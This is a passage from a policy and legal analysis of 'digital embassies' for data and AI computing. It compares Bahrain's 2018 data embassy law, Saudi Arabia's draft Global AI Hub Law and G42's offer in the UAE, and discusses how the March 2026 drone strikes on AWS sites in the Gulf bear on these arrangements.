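### Powers that Bahrain keeps

The building, the machines, the power supply and the staff remain under Bahraini law. No section of the 2018 law forbids officials from entering a data centre or seizing hardware. Police with a warrant could presumably remove a server as evidence against the provider, although reading a foreign customer's files on it would conflict with section 3.

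Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia is nearly the opposite of Bahrain's law. Luxembourg promised to keep its officials out of the premises but still applies its own law there where relevant, while Bahrain gave up applying its law to the content but kept its access to the premises. Bahrain's terms are better on paper for a guest that fears a hostile court order, but one that fears a police raid would be safer with Luxembourg's.

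Bahrain's cabinet, the Council of Ministers, decides by regulation, published in the Official Gazette, which foreign states and data centres the law covers. Section 4 sets no criteria for approval and does not require the foreign state to ask for it, agree to it or offer anything in return. If a provider has several data centres in Bahrain, approval of one covers them all.

The cabinet can remove a state or a data centre from the list in the same way. The law then continues to apply for 120 days, compared with the 24 months' notice in Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia. Four months may be enough for a bank to copy its files to another country, but hardly enough to find a new site for a large AI cluster. The 120 days apply only to removals from the list, so a new decree that amended or repealed the 2018 law could set a shorter period.

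Luxembourg could not lawfully change its agreement with Estonia without Estonia's consent, and a dispute would go to arbitrators. Bahrain's law provides no tribunal where a guest state could challenge a change to that law. The guest state could protest, and its companies could sue in Bahrain's courts or rely on their contracts. Section 5 of the law preserves any extra protection under international agreements, so a guest state with enough bargaining power could also negotiate a treaty.

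The advantage of a host statute is speed. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on digital embassies written with the consultancy Bain, describes treaties as offering strong inviolability and host statutes as quicker to put into practice. With its law in place, Bahrain can add a guest by cabinet decision, without asking parliament to approve a new treaty.

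### Approved states and actual use

Bahrain's Official Gazette published the decree on 29 November 2018, and it took effect the next day. It had no practical effect at first because the cabinet had not approved any states or data centres. In March 2020, the law firm Al Tamimi reported in *Diplomatic immunity for data: Bahrain's data embassy law* that there were still none. Spain became the first approved state later that year.

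By September 2024 there were ten, according to the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body to which Bahrain belongs:

- Spain
- the United Arab Emirates
- Brazil
- Israel
- the United States
- Switzerland
- Egypt
- the Maldives
- Oman
- Brunei

Bahrain has since announced more grants of "sovereignty" over data, often during state visits. Its Information & eGovernment Authority reported grants to Italy in *Italian Republic Granted Sovereignty Over Data in Bahrain-based Cloud Computing Centers* (2025), to Cyprus in *Bahrain and Cyprus sign Data Sovereignty initiative* (2026) and to Bermuda in *In line with the Visit of the Prime Minister of Bermuda* (2026). TradeArabia's *Malaysia granted sovereignty over Bahrain cloud subscriber data* reported a similar promise to Malaysia.

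Cyprus signed a memorandum of understanding, while Brunei received a certificate signed by a minister from each country, as The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain grants Brunei data sovereignty, signs six deals* recounts. The law requires a published cabinet regulation, and neither document is one. The Daily Tribune's *Saudi Arabia given sovereignty over subscriber data*, which dates from 2022 or earlier, reported that Bahrain had decided to grant Saudi Arabia the same right, but Saudi Arabia was not among the ten approved states in 2024. A company that relied on the announcement might have found that Bahraini law still governed its files.

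Data centres also need approval, and it is similarly unclear whether any have received it. The Digital Cooperation Organization lists seven cabinet decisions under the law from 2020 to 2023, and all seven titles refer to foreign states. One of the decisions may also name data centres, or the cabinet may have approved them separately. If the cabinet has not approved any, the law does not yet apply to anyone's data.

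There is little public evidence that anyone has used the law. The announcements about Italy, Cyprus and Bermuda do not name any customers. Mogielnicki names two organisations that chose AWS's Bahraini data centres, the sovereign wealth fund Mumtalakat and the University of Bahrain, but both are Bahraini, so the law does not cover them.

A World Economic Forum paper states that Bahrain allows data in its cloud centres to remain under Swiss law, which looks like a working example. The paper cites a 2022 report by Bahrain's state news agency that Bahrain had granted Switzerland jurisdiction over such data. Switzerland is on the list, so the paper correctly describes what Bahrain permits for Swiss entities, but this does not show that any Swiss entity has stored data there. The paper also says that individual providers give approval case by case, whereas under the law the cabinet does.

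At Davos in January 2026, Bahrain's finance minister, Sheikh Salman bin Khalifa Al-Khalifa, used the example of a German company to say that its data in Bahrain is subject to German law and that others can reach it only through a German court order, Arab News reported. But Germany was not among the ten approved states, and the later announcements about Italy, Malaysia, Cyprus and Bermuda don't mention it. Unless Germany is approved, a German company would have no protection under the 2018 law. The minister's account was also too narrow, because section 3 gives power to a foreign state's public authorities as well as its courts. A regulator's order could therefore be enough.

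Bahrain had not adapted the law to AI training clusters by July 2024, the date of the ministry's consolidated text. The Digital Cooperation Organization found that the country had no dedicated AI law, although it had published ethical guidelines and mentioned a future AI strategy in official documents. In Davos the minister presented the 2018 law alongside a new undersea cable and other infrastructure for AI-driven industries, and Arab News mentions no plan to amend the law. An AI company would therefore have to rely on the phrase "computational results", whereas Saudi Arabia has drafted a law specifically for AI hubs.

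### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, less than a month after the announcement about Bermuda, Iranian drones damaged three AWS facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating against its neighbours after the United States and Israel launched a major attack on it. Amazon at first reported only that "objects" had hit a data centre in the UAE and caused "sparks and fire", according to Technology Magazine's *Iran-US-Israel War*.

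The next day Amazon confirmed that drones had directly struck the two UAE sites. In Bahrain, a drone landed near the building and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The company described structural damage and disrupted power, and crews had to suppress fires.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and connections, so that a fault in one zone should leave the others running. The strikes took two of the three zones in the UAE region offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Rented servers, file storage and databases failed. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported about 60 disrupted AWS services. Customers of banks, payment firms, ride-hailing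 companies and food delivery apps also lost service.

On 3 March, two days after the attack, Moho Amer (2026) reported in *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* that Amazon had fully restored three services, while more than a dozen others remained disrupted. Disruption continued on 11 March, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*.

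Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs much of the country's missile and drone programme, said it had targeted the Bahrain facility because of the US military's workloads there, the same article reports. This is the attacker's justification and does not prove that the facility held any such workloads. But according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, the military does use AWS to run an unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Iran also threatened other data centres in the region.

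The research firm Uptime Institute called the March 2026 drone strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, one of the few companies that run cloud services on a global scale. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) reports that analysts saw the Gulf strikes as a sign of a new kind of war, in which AI's growing strategic role makes data centres a target.

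### Protection from attack

Bahrain's 2018 law governs which courts may give orders about a guest's data, and it did not bind Iran, so it could not have helped a guest whose servers were destroyed in a drone strike. A treaty like Estonia's requires the host to protect the premises from damage, but it would not have bound Iran either. Under such a treaty, a guest could at most have claimed that the host had defended the site less well than its own facilities.

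Under the law of armed conflict, which does bind an attacker, a civilian building becomes a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre that runs an army's software might meet this test. The attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians, so a Cypriot land register stored in the same building would count against the strike, but it would not make the building immune from attack. A tenant in a shared data centre therefore takes on risk from the other tenants, whose identities the provider may well keep secret.

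The data centre's role in making Bahrain a target is harder to judge, because the country hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and Iran would probably have attacked it anyway. But the Guard's statement is direct evidence that Iran regarded the computing as a reason to strike. A host that attracts foreign customers also gains some of their enemies. Bahrain's list of approved states included the United States and Israel, although nothing suggests that Iran used the list to choose its targets. A frontier AI cluster used by a foreign army would be a more attractive target than stored company files, and the host's population would be living around it.

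A guest also cannot assume that its allies will defend its servers. Italy and Spain belong to NATO, but its mutual defence promise covers members' territory in Europe, North America and Turkey, and their forces in and around that area. It does not cover an Italian company's files in Bahrain. Estonia is in a better position, since an attack on its servers in Luxembourg would also be an attack on Luxembourg, a NATO member. The servers would have this protection even without Estonia's data embassy treaty with Luxembourg, because it comes from their location. States could write a duty of defence into a digital embassy agreement, but a small host might be unable to fulfil it, and a large one might be unwilling to go to war over a guest's servers.

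### Copies in several countries

Advocates of data embassies can reply that no single site needs to survive. If a guest keeps copies with several hosts, an attacker has to destroy every copy, and each strike risks a conflict with another country. Estonia put copies abroad for much the same reason.

The benefit depends on whether the sites would fail together. If each has a one in twenty chance of destruction in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both that year is one in 400. If the same war would destroy both, the chance remains close to one in twenty. The March strikes were closer to the second case, because they disabled two availability zones designed to fail separately and hit Bahrain and the UAE on the same day. A guest with one copy in each country could have lost access to both. Keeping one copy in the Gulf and another in northern Europe would have been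 much safer.

Storing copies farther away makes them harder to protect legally, because Bahrain's law covers only the copy in Bahrain. The guest needs an arrangement with each additional host, and each host has its own rules on who may enter, whose law applies and how much notice the host must give. Someone who wants to read the data needs only one copy, so the data is only as safe from disclosure as the weakest arrangement makes it.

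The reply is only partly convincing for AI. A company can copy a model's weights to another country in hours or days, and it can save its progress during a training run so that a strike destroys only the most recent work. But it needs another cluster of similar size to resume training, and few guests could afford to keep one idle in case of war. Extra copies of the weights also give thieves more places to steal them from. A government may accept this risk for a land register, much of which is public anyway, but be far less willing to accept it for a model it considers dangerous in a rival's hands.

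## Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law

Saudi Arabia has drafted a law that combines the approaches of Luxembourg and Bahrain. It would give foreign governments their own sites under a treaty, as Luxembourg did for Estonia, and put cloud customers' data under foreign law, as Bahrain did in 2018. It would also let a foreign company run a data centre in Saudi Arabia under another state's law, the option that best fits a frontier AI cluster.

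The law is not in force, and in early December 2026 it was apparently still under review. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), the Saudi telecoms and cloud computing regulator, published the draft on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, a law firm's guide, states that the Kingdom has not enacted it. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a blog post from June, described it as "currently under review". DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a consultancy's survey from July, lists nine new Saudi policies and consultations on AI and data, but not the hub law. No report of its adoption seems to have appeared since.

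According to the law firm Reed Smith (2025), the law would take effect sixty days after publication in the Official Gazette, so even a text published in December 2026 would not apply until 2027. Until the law takes effect, foreign companies' servers in the Kingdom remain under ordinary Saudi law, including its data protection act and cybersecurity rules. The government may change the April 2025 text before adopting it.

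### What counts as a hub

The draft is ten pages long and uses the term "AI" only in its title. O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, that the text refers instead to "advanced technologies". CMS describes the draft as a law on data hosting that does not regulate AI systems. A hub would therefore have no Saudi rules on how to test a model or when to stop training one, and any such rules would have to come from the guest state.

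Under the draft law, a hub is either a whole data centre or a physically isolated and clearly marked part of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). The Vienna Convention leaves open whether part of someone else's data centre can count as protected premises, and this definition settles the question.

The draft calls a state that has signed a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia a "guest country" and one that only needs Saudi approval a "designated foreign state". A "competent authority", which the cabinet has yet to name, would approve the participants and keep a register of hubs, foreign states and agreements. If the register were public, companies could avoid the uncertainty they face in Bahrain over which states its cabinet has approved.

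The draft law offers private, extended and virtual hubs, and the differences between them matter most when the host state wants data held at a hub. Suppose a developer from country A stores the weights of its best model in Saudi Arabia and is training a successor there. A Saudi security agency suspects that the new model could help someone attack Saudi oil installations, so it asks for a copy of the weights and the records of the training run.

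### Private hubs

A private hub is for the sole use of a foreign government. That government signs a bilateral agreement with Saudi Arabia and runs the site under its own law. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft's promise of "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack".

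On paper this is broader than what Estonia received, because it covers staff and more than storage equipment. "Technology stack" normally means all the hardware and software behind a service, so it would easily cover AI chips. But the word "appropriate" leaves the extent of each immunity to negotiation, and a guest country with little bargaining power might get much less than one with more.

O'Connell explains that Saudi officials could enter only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency. The fire exception resembles Luxembourg's, but "national emergency" is much broader. It could include a war or serious unrest, when a guest would most want the host's soldiers to stay out. A careful guest would ask for the bilateral agreement to define the term and to give it the right to have its own staff present when officials enter.

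If the agreement makes the data immune, Saudi courts could not order its disclosure, but the guest's own courts and authorities could. Al Tamimi & Company's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), an article-by-article summary, says the guest is fully responsible for managing operations, which must follow international law and must not compromise the Kingdom's infrastructure or digital goals. Saudi Arabia provides protection and the necessary resources. For a large cluster, those resources would have to include electricity, and the guest would want the agreement to specify how much.

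The developer in the example could not use a private hub itself. A's government would have to acquire the model or hire the developer to train one for it. The Saudi agency would then have to make its request to A's government, which could refuse. After a refusal, the agency could enter only in an emergency, and a suspicion about what a model might do is hardly an emergency in the way a fire is. Otherwise, the agency could ask the cabinet to cancel the agreement.

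### Extended hubs

An extended hub requires a bilateral agreement between the guest country and Saudi Arabia, and a separate agreement signed by the operator, the company that will run the site. The competent authority must approve the arrangement.

The law firms disagree about whose data an extended hub would hold. O'Connell describes the hub as hosting data for a guest country, while Clyde & Co describes an operator that hosts data for itself or its subscribers. The regulator's announcement supports Clyde & Co's reading, since CST (2025) lists major AI and cloud computing companies as the model's target. If Clyde & Co is right, the Saudi law would cover a cluster that a foreign AI company built purely for its own use, whereas Bahrain's law would not.

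The guest country's law governs the operator's services inside the hub. According to Al Tamimi, the operator remains subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless it has a specific exemption. Saudi law would therefore apply to a sales office in Riyadh or local bank accounts.

The draft is less clear about who may enter an extended hub. Al Tamimi reads it as applying the private hub's provisions to extended hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds only a hint of this in the text and calls the wording "not crystal clear". On Al Tamimi's reading, a private company could receive protection close to an embassy's, which Luxembourg was unwilling to give any company. On a narrower reading, Saudi police could search the building with a warrant, even though foreign law governed the data on the machines.

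The operator is fully responsible for managing the site, but the guest country must guarantee that the operator obeys the relevant laws and follows international best practice on data protection, cybersecurity and data centre services. This is a significant addition to the Bahraini model, which requires no promises from the guest state. With the guarantee, Saudi Arabia can complain to the guest government if the operator's security is poor. The guest also has a reason to supervise the operator, because it might have to answer for the operator's failures. Some governments may refuse these terms, since few would want to vouch for a private company's cybersecurity in another country.

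If the developer in the example ran an extended hub under A's law, the Saudi agency's powers would depend on the draft's unclear wording about privileges. If the hub had the same protections as a private hub, the agency would have to ask the developer or A's government for the weights, and either could refuse. Without those protections, the agency might get a Saudi warrant and seize the machines, but there would then be a legal dispute over whether it could read their contents.

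Under either reading, the agency could also question employees at the developer's Riyadh office and demand any copies or passwords they held there, because the office is outside the hub. To get the law's full benefit, a developer would have to run the cluster without giving its local office any access to the weights.

If the operator came from a third country, as when an American company runs an extended hub for Japan, the operator's home state would keep its claims, as it does in Bahrain.

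### Virtual hubs

A virtual hub closely resembles the Bahraini model. A company incorporated in Saudi Arabia runs the data centre and sells computing to customers, whose content falls under the law of a designated foreign state. The Saudi authority must approve the provider and the foreign state. Clyde & Co says a bilateral agreement may not be required, though Al Tamimi mentions agreements that grant "data sovereignty" to the foreign state or other authorities.

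The designated state must be one where the customer is domiciled or incorporated, so a company cannot freely choose the most convenient law. It could come close, however, by setting up a subsidiary in an approved state with few rules on AI and having it sign the cloud contract. Saudi Arabia could refuse to designate such a state, but it would have little commercial reason to unless the state's weak rules also threatened Saudi interests.

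Courts and authorities in the designated state may issue binding orders to produce, disclose or preserve content, and Saudi authorities help enforce them once they are final. Al Tamimi adds that the foreign authorities are to exercise "appropriate oversight, investigation and enforcement powers". These powers might be limited to sending orders from abroad, or they might allow A's AI inspectors to visit the data centre. If they allow visits, the law would provide the host's consent, which the inspectors otherwise lack.

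CMS lists no privileges for virtual hubs. The building that houses a virtual hub belongs to a Saudi company, and Saudi police could presumably enter it as they would any other business.

The rule on liability is oddly worded. It makes customer content subject to the "exclusive jurisdiction, responsibility and liability" of the foreign courts and authorities. Read literally, this would make A's courts and authorities liable for whatever A's companies store in Saudi Arabia. More plausibly, it means that A's courts decide who is liable. If Saudi Arabia did intend to pass responsibility to A, it would need a treaty, because a Saudi statute cannot bind A.

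In the example, the developer would be a customer renting chips from the Saudi provider. The agency should ordinarily ask A's authorities for the weights. But the draft lets Saudi Arabia "take action" where its authorities reasonably consider that hosting or processing the content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state", or interference in another state's internal affairs. The agency would rely on this clause because it suspects a threat to oil installations and need only show that the harm is possible. It would also be dealing with a Saudi company whose managers live in the Kingdom and whose licence depends on the government.

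The agency would have a much weaker case if it only wanted the model for its own use or to give to a Saudi competitor, because none of the reported exceptions covers curiosity or commercial advantage. However, the developer might never learn the real reason for the request.

### Does "customer content" cover a training run?

Most inputs and outputs of a training run would count as customer content. Pinsent Masons reports that the term covers software, applications, data, text, audio, video and images that an organisation or its users "store, transmit or process" through the hub. The training program is software, and the training material and weights are data. The developer stores the weights in the hub every time it saves its progress. The Saudi definition apparently does not mention "computational results", as Bahrain's does, but this should make little difference to results once they are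 stored.

The training run itself is harder to classify, as it is under Bahrain's law. The word "process" extends the definition to data that the machines are working on, so the data keeps its foreign status when training begins. This does not mean that foreign law decides whether training may take place. The Saudi reservation mentions the *act* of hosting or processing content as well as the content, which suggests that the drafters saw the two as separate and wanted to keep some control over the act.

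If A's regulator ordered the developer to stop training, A could call the order an enforcement measure "in respect of the customer content", the phrase in Al Tamimi's summary. The developer would have to obey regardless, because it is A's company. A would need Saudi help only if the developer defied the order and the provider kept the chips running. O'Connell lists orders to produce, disclose or preserve content, but none to stop a computation, so Saudi Arabia could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to enforce A's order.

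Conversely, Saudi Arabia could end a run without accessing or altering the content. It could ration electricity or require its providers to limit how many chips one customer may use. Such a rule would apply to a Saudi company's machines, and A's exclusive jurisdiction over the content would not obviously prevent it.

This problem is smaller in private and extended hubs. CMS describes those as hosting "data, applications, infrastructure and services", which is broad enough to include the chips and the computing done on them. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications, Space, and Technology Commission closes consultation on draft Global AI Hub*, an entry in a policy tracker, also lists AI development among the activities the draft would regulate, but this is the tracker's own classification and would carry little weight in court. A sentence in the law or the bilateral agreement stating that the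 guest's law governs training as well as the data would remove most of the doubt.

### Cancellation and the 120 days

The Saudi cabinet or its delegate may end any agreement or approval under the law to protect the Kingdom's "safety, national security, and sovereignty", or if the Kingdom no longer has diplomatic relations with the guest. Under a separate clause, nothing in the law is to be read as prejudicing Saudi safety, national security, diplomatic relations or sovereignty. A Saudi court unsure how far a guest's protection extended would therefore have reason to favour the Saudi state.

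Under the Saudi draft, a break in diplomatic relations would be a ground for ending a data embassy's protection, whereas an ordinary embassy's premises and archives stay protected after a break. Relations can break down suddenly, as they did when Saudi Arabia and several of its allies cut ties with Qatar in June 2017. Saudi Arabia did not restore relations until January 2021.

Protection would continue after cancellation, but accounts differ on how long. Pinsent Masons reports that the law would keep applying for 120 days from the date termination takes effect, or longer if the notice allows it, and does not limit this to one type of hub. Al Tamimi ties the 120 days to virtual hubs and says the bilateral agreement would set the period for private and extended hubs. Reed Smith's account is closer to Al Tamimi's, giving an agreed period or up to 120 days depending on the hub. If Al Tamimi is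 right, A's government could ask for the 24 months that Estonia has in Luxembourg, while a customer in a virtual hub would have 120 days, as in Bahrain.

The 120 days are probably enough time to retrieve data. A model with a trillion parameters stored at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, and a connection of ten gigabits per second could copy it in under half an hour. Ten petabytes of training data would take about three months at the same speed. The exceptions presumably still apply during this period, so Saudi authorities could try to stop the transfer if they considered the model harmful.

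Pinsent Masons says the 120 days are for moving data and services to other hosting providers, so the drafters seem to have been thinking more about data than chips. In a virtual hub the chips belong to the provider, and a customer that leaves loses only its access to them. A developer that built its own cluster in an extended hub would lose the building and the power supply even if it shipped the chips out, and a replacement site would take far longer than four months to arrange. Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026) reports that in August 2026 AWS and Humain, a company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, promised up to 50 megawatts in the Kingdom's first "AI Zone" by 2028.

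### Why the Kingdom would keep these powers

Some of the exceptions, such as entry in a fire, are easy to defend. The phrase "or any other state" in the virtual hub's reservation also makes sense. If someone used servers in Saudi Arabia to attack a neighbour's power grid, the neighbour would complain to Riyadh first, and a government that had given up every power over the site could do nothing to stop the attack.

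The power to cancel also helps Saudi Arabia protect its own security. A private hub would be a foreign government's computing centre on Saudi soil, connected to Saudi networks but closed to Saudi officials, and the guest could use it for spying. The power also makes it easier to approve guests, because the Kingdom can correct a mistake. Without it, the Kingdom might offer hubs only to its closest allies.

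These reasons justify keeping some power to intervene, but not necessarily one this broad. Saudi Arabia could protect itself against an attack launched from a hub by cutting the hub's network connection, without seizing anything or reading the weights. It could let an independent expert examine a suspicious model. If a cancellation were not urgent, it could give two years' notice and pay compensation for the building. The bilateral agreements could include all of this and send disputes to arbitrators, and Saudi Arabia could not then use its own statute as an excuse for breaking the treaty. But if the agreement repeated the cabinet's power to cancel on national security grounds, using that power in good faith would not break the treaty.

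### Would a guest risk a large cluster?

A government that wanted only a backup of its records could accept the draft's terms fairly easily, because dealing with a cancellation would take some money and a few months' work.

A frontier AI cluster is a much larger commitment, and a virtual hub would be a poor place for it, mainly because of the "harmful act" clause. A model that is good at finding software flaws might satisfy that clause merely because someone could misuse it, and this is easier to argue for more capable models. The clause would be most likely to apply to the models that a developer most wanted to protect. An extended hub could be considerably safer, but only if the bilateral agreement made the premises inviolable, covered the training run and provided a long exit period. Most of the security would then come from the treaty, and A's government would have to be willing to negotiate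 it and guarantee the developer's conduct.

Companies are investing in the Kingdom without waiting for the law. AWS planned to open its first Saudi cloud region in December 2026. Earlier that year, the communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, said the country's data centre capacity had grown from under 80 megawatts to over 440, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The government plans more than 14 gigawatts, about thirty times that capacity, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

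This investment shows that companies can do business in Saudi Arabia without hub status. AWS can serve Saudi customers under Saudi law, as it serves customers under local law in many countries. The investment is weaker evidence that hub status is unnecessary for a developer that wants to keep its most valuable weights in the Kingdom, or for a foreign government that wants to train a military model there. Either would also have to consider the risk of attack, since drones struck AWS sites in Bahrain and the UAE in March 2026.

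A guest's best protection may be Saudi Arabia's wish to attract foreign customers. The government hopes to fill 14 gigawatts of data centres with them, and seizing one customer's model would put much of that business at risk because the others would notice. With Humain as a partner, the Saudi state would also lose money if a joint site closed. In ordinary years, these incentives would probably restrain the government more than the wording of the exceptions. They would be weakest in a crisis, when the cabinet might believe that a model threatened the country or was worth more than the customers it would lose by seizing it.

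## Digital embassies for AI computing: the UAE, India and the proposed international framework

Saudi Arabia's proposed hubs would rest on a statute, but in the neighbouring United Arab Emirates a company has taken the lead. On 20 January 2026 G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, launched "Digital Embassies", an offer to run foreign governments' AI systems under those governments' own laws. The day before, the UAE and India had agreed to look into digital embassies between them. In May the World Economic Forum and the Tony Blair Institute each published guidance for governments that want a digital embassy.

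### From backup to AI computing

Estonia's backup fits in part of a data centre. AI computing needs much more land, water and electricity. According to the World Economic Forum, a single site for training AI models may need at least 200 acres (81 hectares), and the largest AI sites may draw 19 million litres of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people. The Tony Blair Institute expects that most countries will be unable to afford such sites. Those countries might seek a digital embassy even if no neighbour threatens them.

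The guest also depends on the arrangement more than Estonia depends on its backup. If a government ran its hospital bookings on AI chips abroad and the host closed the site, patients would lose the service the same day.

Distance also matters more. A backup can sit on another continent, but live services hosted that far away suffer from delays and broken connections, so the Institute suggests starting with nearby partners or existing allies. However, a nearby host is more likely to be caught up in the same war, as happened in the Gulf in March 2026.

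### What G42 launched

G42's offer combines agreements between governments with software controls. The agreements settle in advance whose law governs the data and systems, and who has authority over them. Core42, G42's computing arm, applies the controls, called Greenshield, to the guest's workloads (the programs and data it runs on the machines). Greenshield covers logins, data handling, security, legal compliance, audit records and recovery from failures. G42 compares sovereignty to a flag that travels with the workload.

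Suppose a health ministry rents chips in Core42's European cluster to run an AI system that reads X-rays. The agreement would state that the law of the ministry's country governs the scans. Greenshield could then restrict access to the ministry's staff, log everyone who opened a file, and block transfers of scans to countries the agreement did not cover. If the ministry later moved the system to a cluster in the UAE, the same controls would apply there.

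These controls are useful, but they cannot replace the host state's consent. The host in this example is a European country, and its police could still seize the machines despite an agreement between the ministry's government and the UAE. G42 partly recognises this by limiting portable jurisdiction to "agreed Digital Embassy environments". Its broader claim, that governments keep full legal authority "regardless of where infrastructure is located", holds only where the host has agreed. The UAE would also keep its power over G42 as its home state. G42 plans to use Microsoft's cloud for some of the service, which also brings in an American company.

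The controls also depend on whoever runs them. Core42 operates both Greenshield and the cloud it runs on, so a guest worried that the UAE might give Core42 an order would want to hold its own encryption keys and have an outside expert check the code. G42's announcement does not mention who would hold the keys.

G42 announced its product without naming any government that had signed an agreement to use it. It mentioned only discussions with partner countries, yet described its offer as emerging as the "de-facto model" for sovereign AI worldwide. Computer Weekly's *G42 introduces Digital Embassies framework for sovereign AI* repeated most of the announcement but called the product only a "potential blueprint". Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, endorsed the launch. This suggests that the UAE would be willing to negotiate such agreements,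 but the endorsement gives a guest no legal rights.

G42 links the offer to the UAE's planned five-gigawatt AI campus, which it expects to reach about half the world's population with a delay of under 60 milliseconds. A short delay matters when a model answers the public's questions but hardly matters during training, so G42 seems to have governments' everyday services in mind.

### The India–UAE statement

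On 19 January 2026 the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, met the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, in New Delhi. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement* (2026), they told their teams to "explore the possibility" of digital embassies under "mutually recognised sovereignty arrangements". The Indian Prime Minister's Office's *List of Outcomes* describes the result in the same terms.

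Elsewhere in the joint statement, the leaders welcomed documents the two sides had signed, including a ten-year liquefied natural gas contract and a letter of intent on defence. The statement mentions no signed document on digital embassies.

Das (2025), in *India in talks with UAE, others to set up data embassies*, cited two unnamed people who said talks on a first UAE data embassy in India were at an advanced stage. But in August 2026 Nighat, in *Data embassies: The new face of sovereignty washing?*, still described India as exploring the idea. Either the two people were too optimistic or the project slowed down.

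The two governments have also not made clear what the site would hold. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, spoke of a secure repository for data that a country considers strategically important, according to the Times of Oman's *India, UAE to explore possibility of establishing 'Digital Embassies'* (2026). That is closer to Estonia's backup than to G42's product. The joint statement deals with AI computing separately. The leaders welcomed a decision to collaborate on a supercomputing cluster in India and agreed to explore cooperation on data centres there, but did not propose embassy status for either.

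### India's plan for GIFT City

In its budget on 1 February 2023, India announced its own plan to host foreign data embassies, as BOOM's *'Data Embassies' To Be Facilitated for GIFT City* (2023) reported. They would be in GIFT City, a financial centre in the state of Gujarat with its own regulator. India would sign a bilateral agreement with each guest country, and the regulator was preparing a single office to handle all approvals, according to Communications Today's *IFSCA readying a single window clearance system for India*.

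The business newspaper Mint reported a somewhat different plan, in which India would create special zones where data centres stored several countries' data. India would keep the data safe, while each embassy handled privacy and access. Mint's unnamed sources expected the first data embassy to be in Andhra Pradesh, on the opposite coast from Gujarat. India may want sites in both states, or its plans may have changed.

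Singapore is one potential guest. *Singapore eyes GIFT City to set up data embassy*, by the technology lawyer Suresh, discusses its interest, and Nighat described talks as continuing in August 2026. Like Monaco, Singapore is too small to keep two storage sites far apart at home, so it has a practical reason to look abroad.

According to the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, India has no legal framework for giving a foreign state's data the kind of immunity that diplomats have. CLT-NLIU's *Can India Host Data Embassies* (2026), an article from an Indian law school, concludes that data protection statutes are not enough and that India needs treaties like Estonia's, which would override ordinary enforcement.

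A treaty may not be enough either. Indian courts generally follow a statute when it conflicts with a treaty, so police with a valid warrant could argue that their ordinary search powers still applied. Before moving data to India, a careful guest state would ask parliament to pass a law protecting the site.

### Malaysia and Switzerland at Davos

On the day of G42's launch, the World Economic Forum held a session on digital embassies at its annual meeting in Davos. Two governments that hope to attract foreign data centres took part, according to Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026).

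Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said that a country cannot import another country's water supply or power grid, but it can put its data centre where there is enough of both. Malaysia is working on its energy and water supplies and on faster approvals for investors. Gobind wanted governments to agree on rules in advance because investors would not want to spend a year or two negotiating them.

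Switzerland's state secretary for foreign affairs, Alexandre Fasel, wanted a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" so that governments would not have to draft each agreement from scratch. He expected host countries to compete for guests, and presented Switzerland as neutral, stable and strong in science. Guests could also use Apertus, a Swiss AI model whose weights and training data are public, and a supercomputer in Lugano.

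The comparison with the Vienna Convention is ambitious. The Convention is a treaty that binds nearly every state, but the Forum cannot bind anyone because it is not a government. Its framework could still save time as a starting point for negotiations, as a standard contract does for a landlord and a tenant.

The head of Switzerland's statistics office asked how the framework would treat different kinds of government data. Cathy Li, who leads the Forum's Centre for AI Excellence, suggested that a state could keep its training data and train its models at home, and go abroad only for inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests. She said many countries had already chosen this division. It makes sense for a government with confidential records, but it doesn't cover a developer that wants to train a frontier model abroad.

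### The Forum's five dimensions of trust

The Forum had planned to launch a draft framework in Jeddah in April 2026 and then consult on it for a year. On 23 March, three weeks after the drone strikes on the Gulf data centres, it postponed the meeting because of "current regional developments", according to the Saudi Ministry of Economy and Planning's *World Economic Forum announces the rescheduling* (2026). The World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published the framework in May instead. They list five areas in which a guest and a host must build trust:

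- political commitment, so that the arrangement survives a change of government
- the legal basis, which defines immunities, access rights, privacy rules, commercial use and how to settle disputes
- data management, which determines what data may go abroad and who may see it
- technical safeguards, such as encryption and the separation of one customer's systems from another's
- operational rules for audits, emergencies and checks on performance

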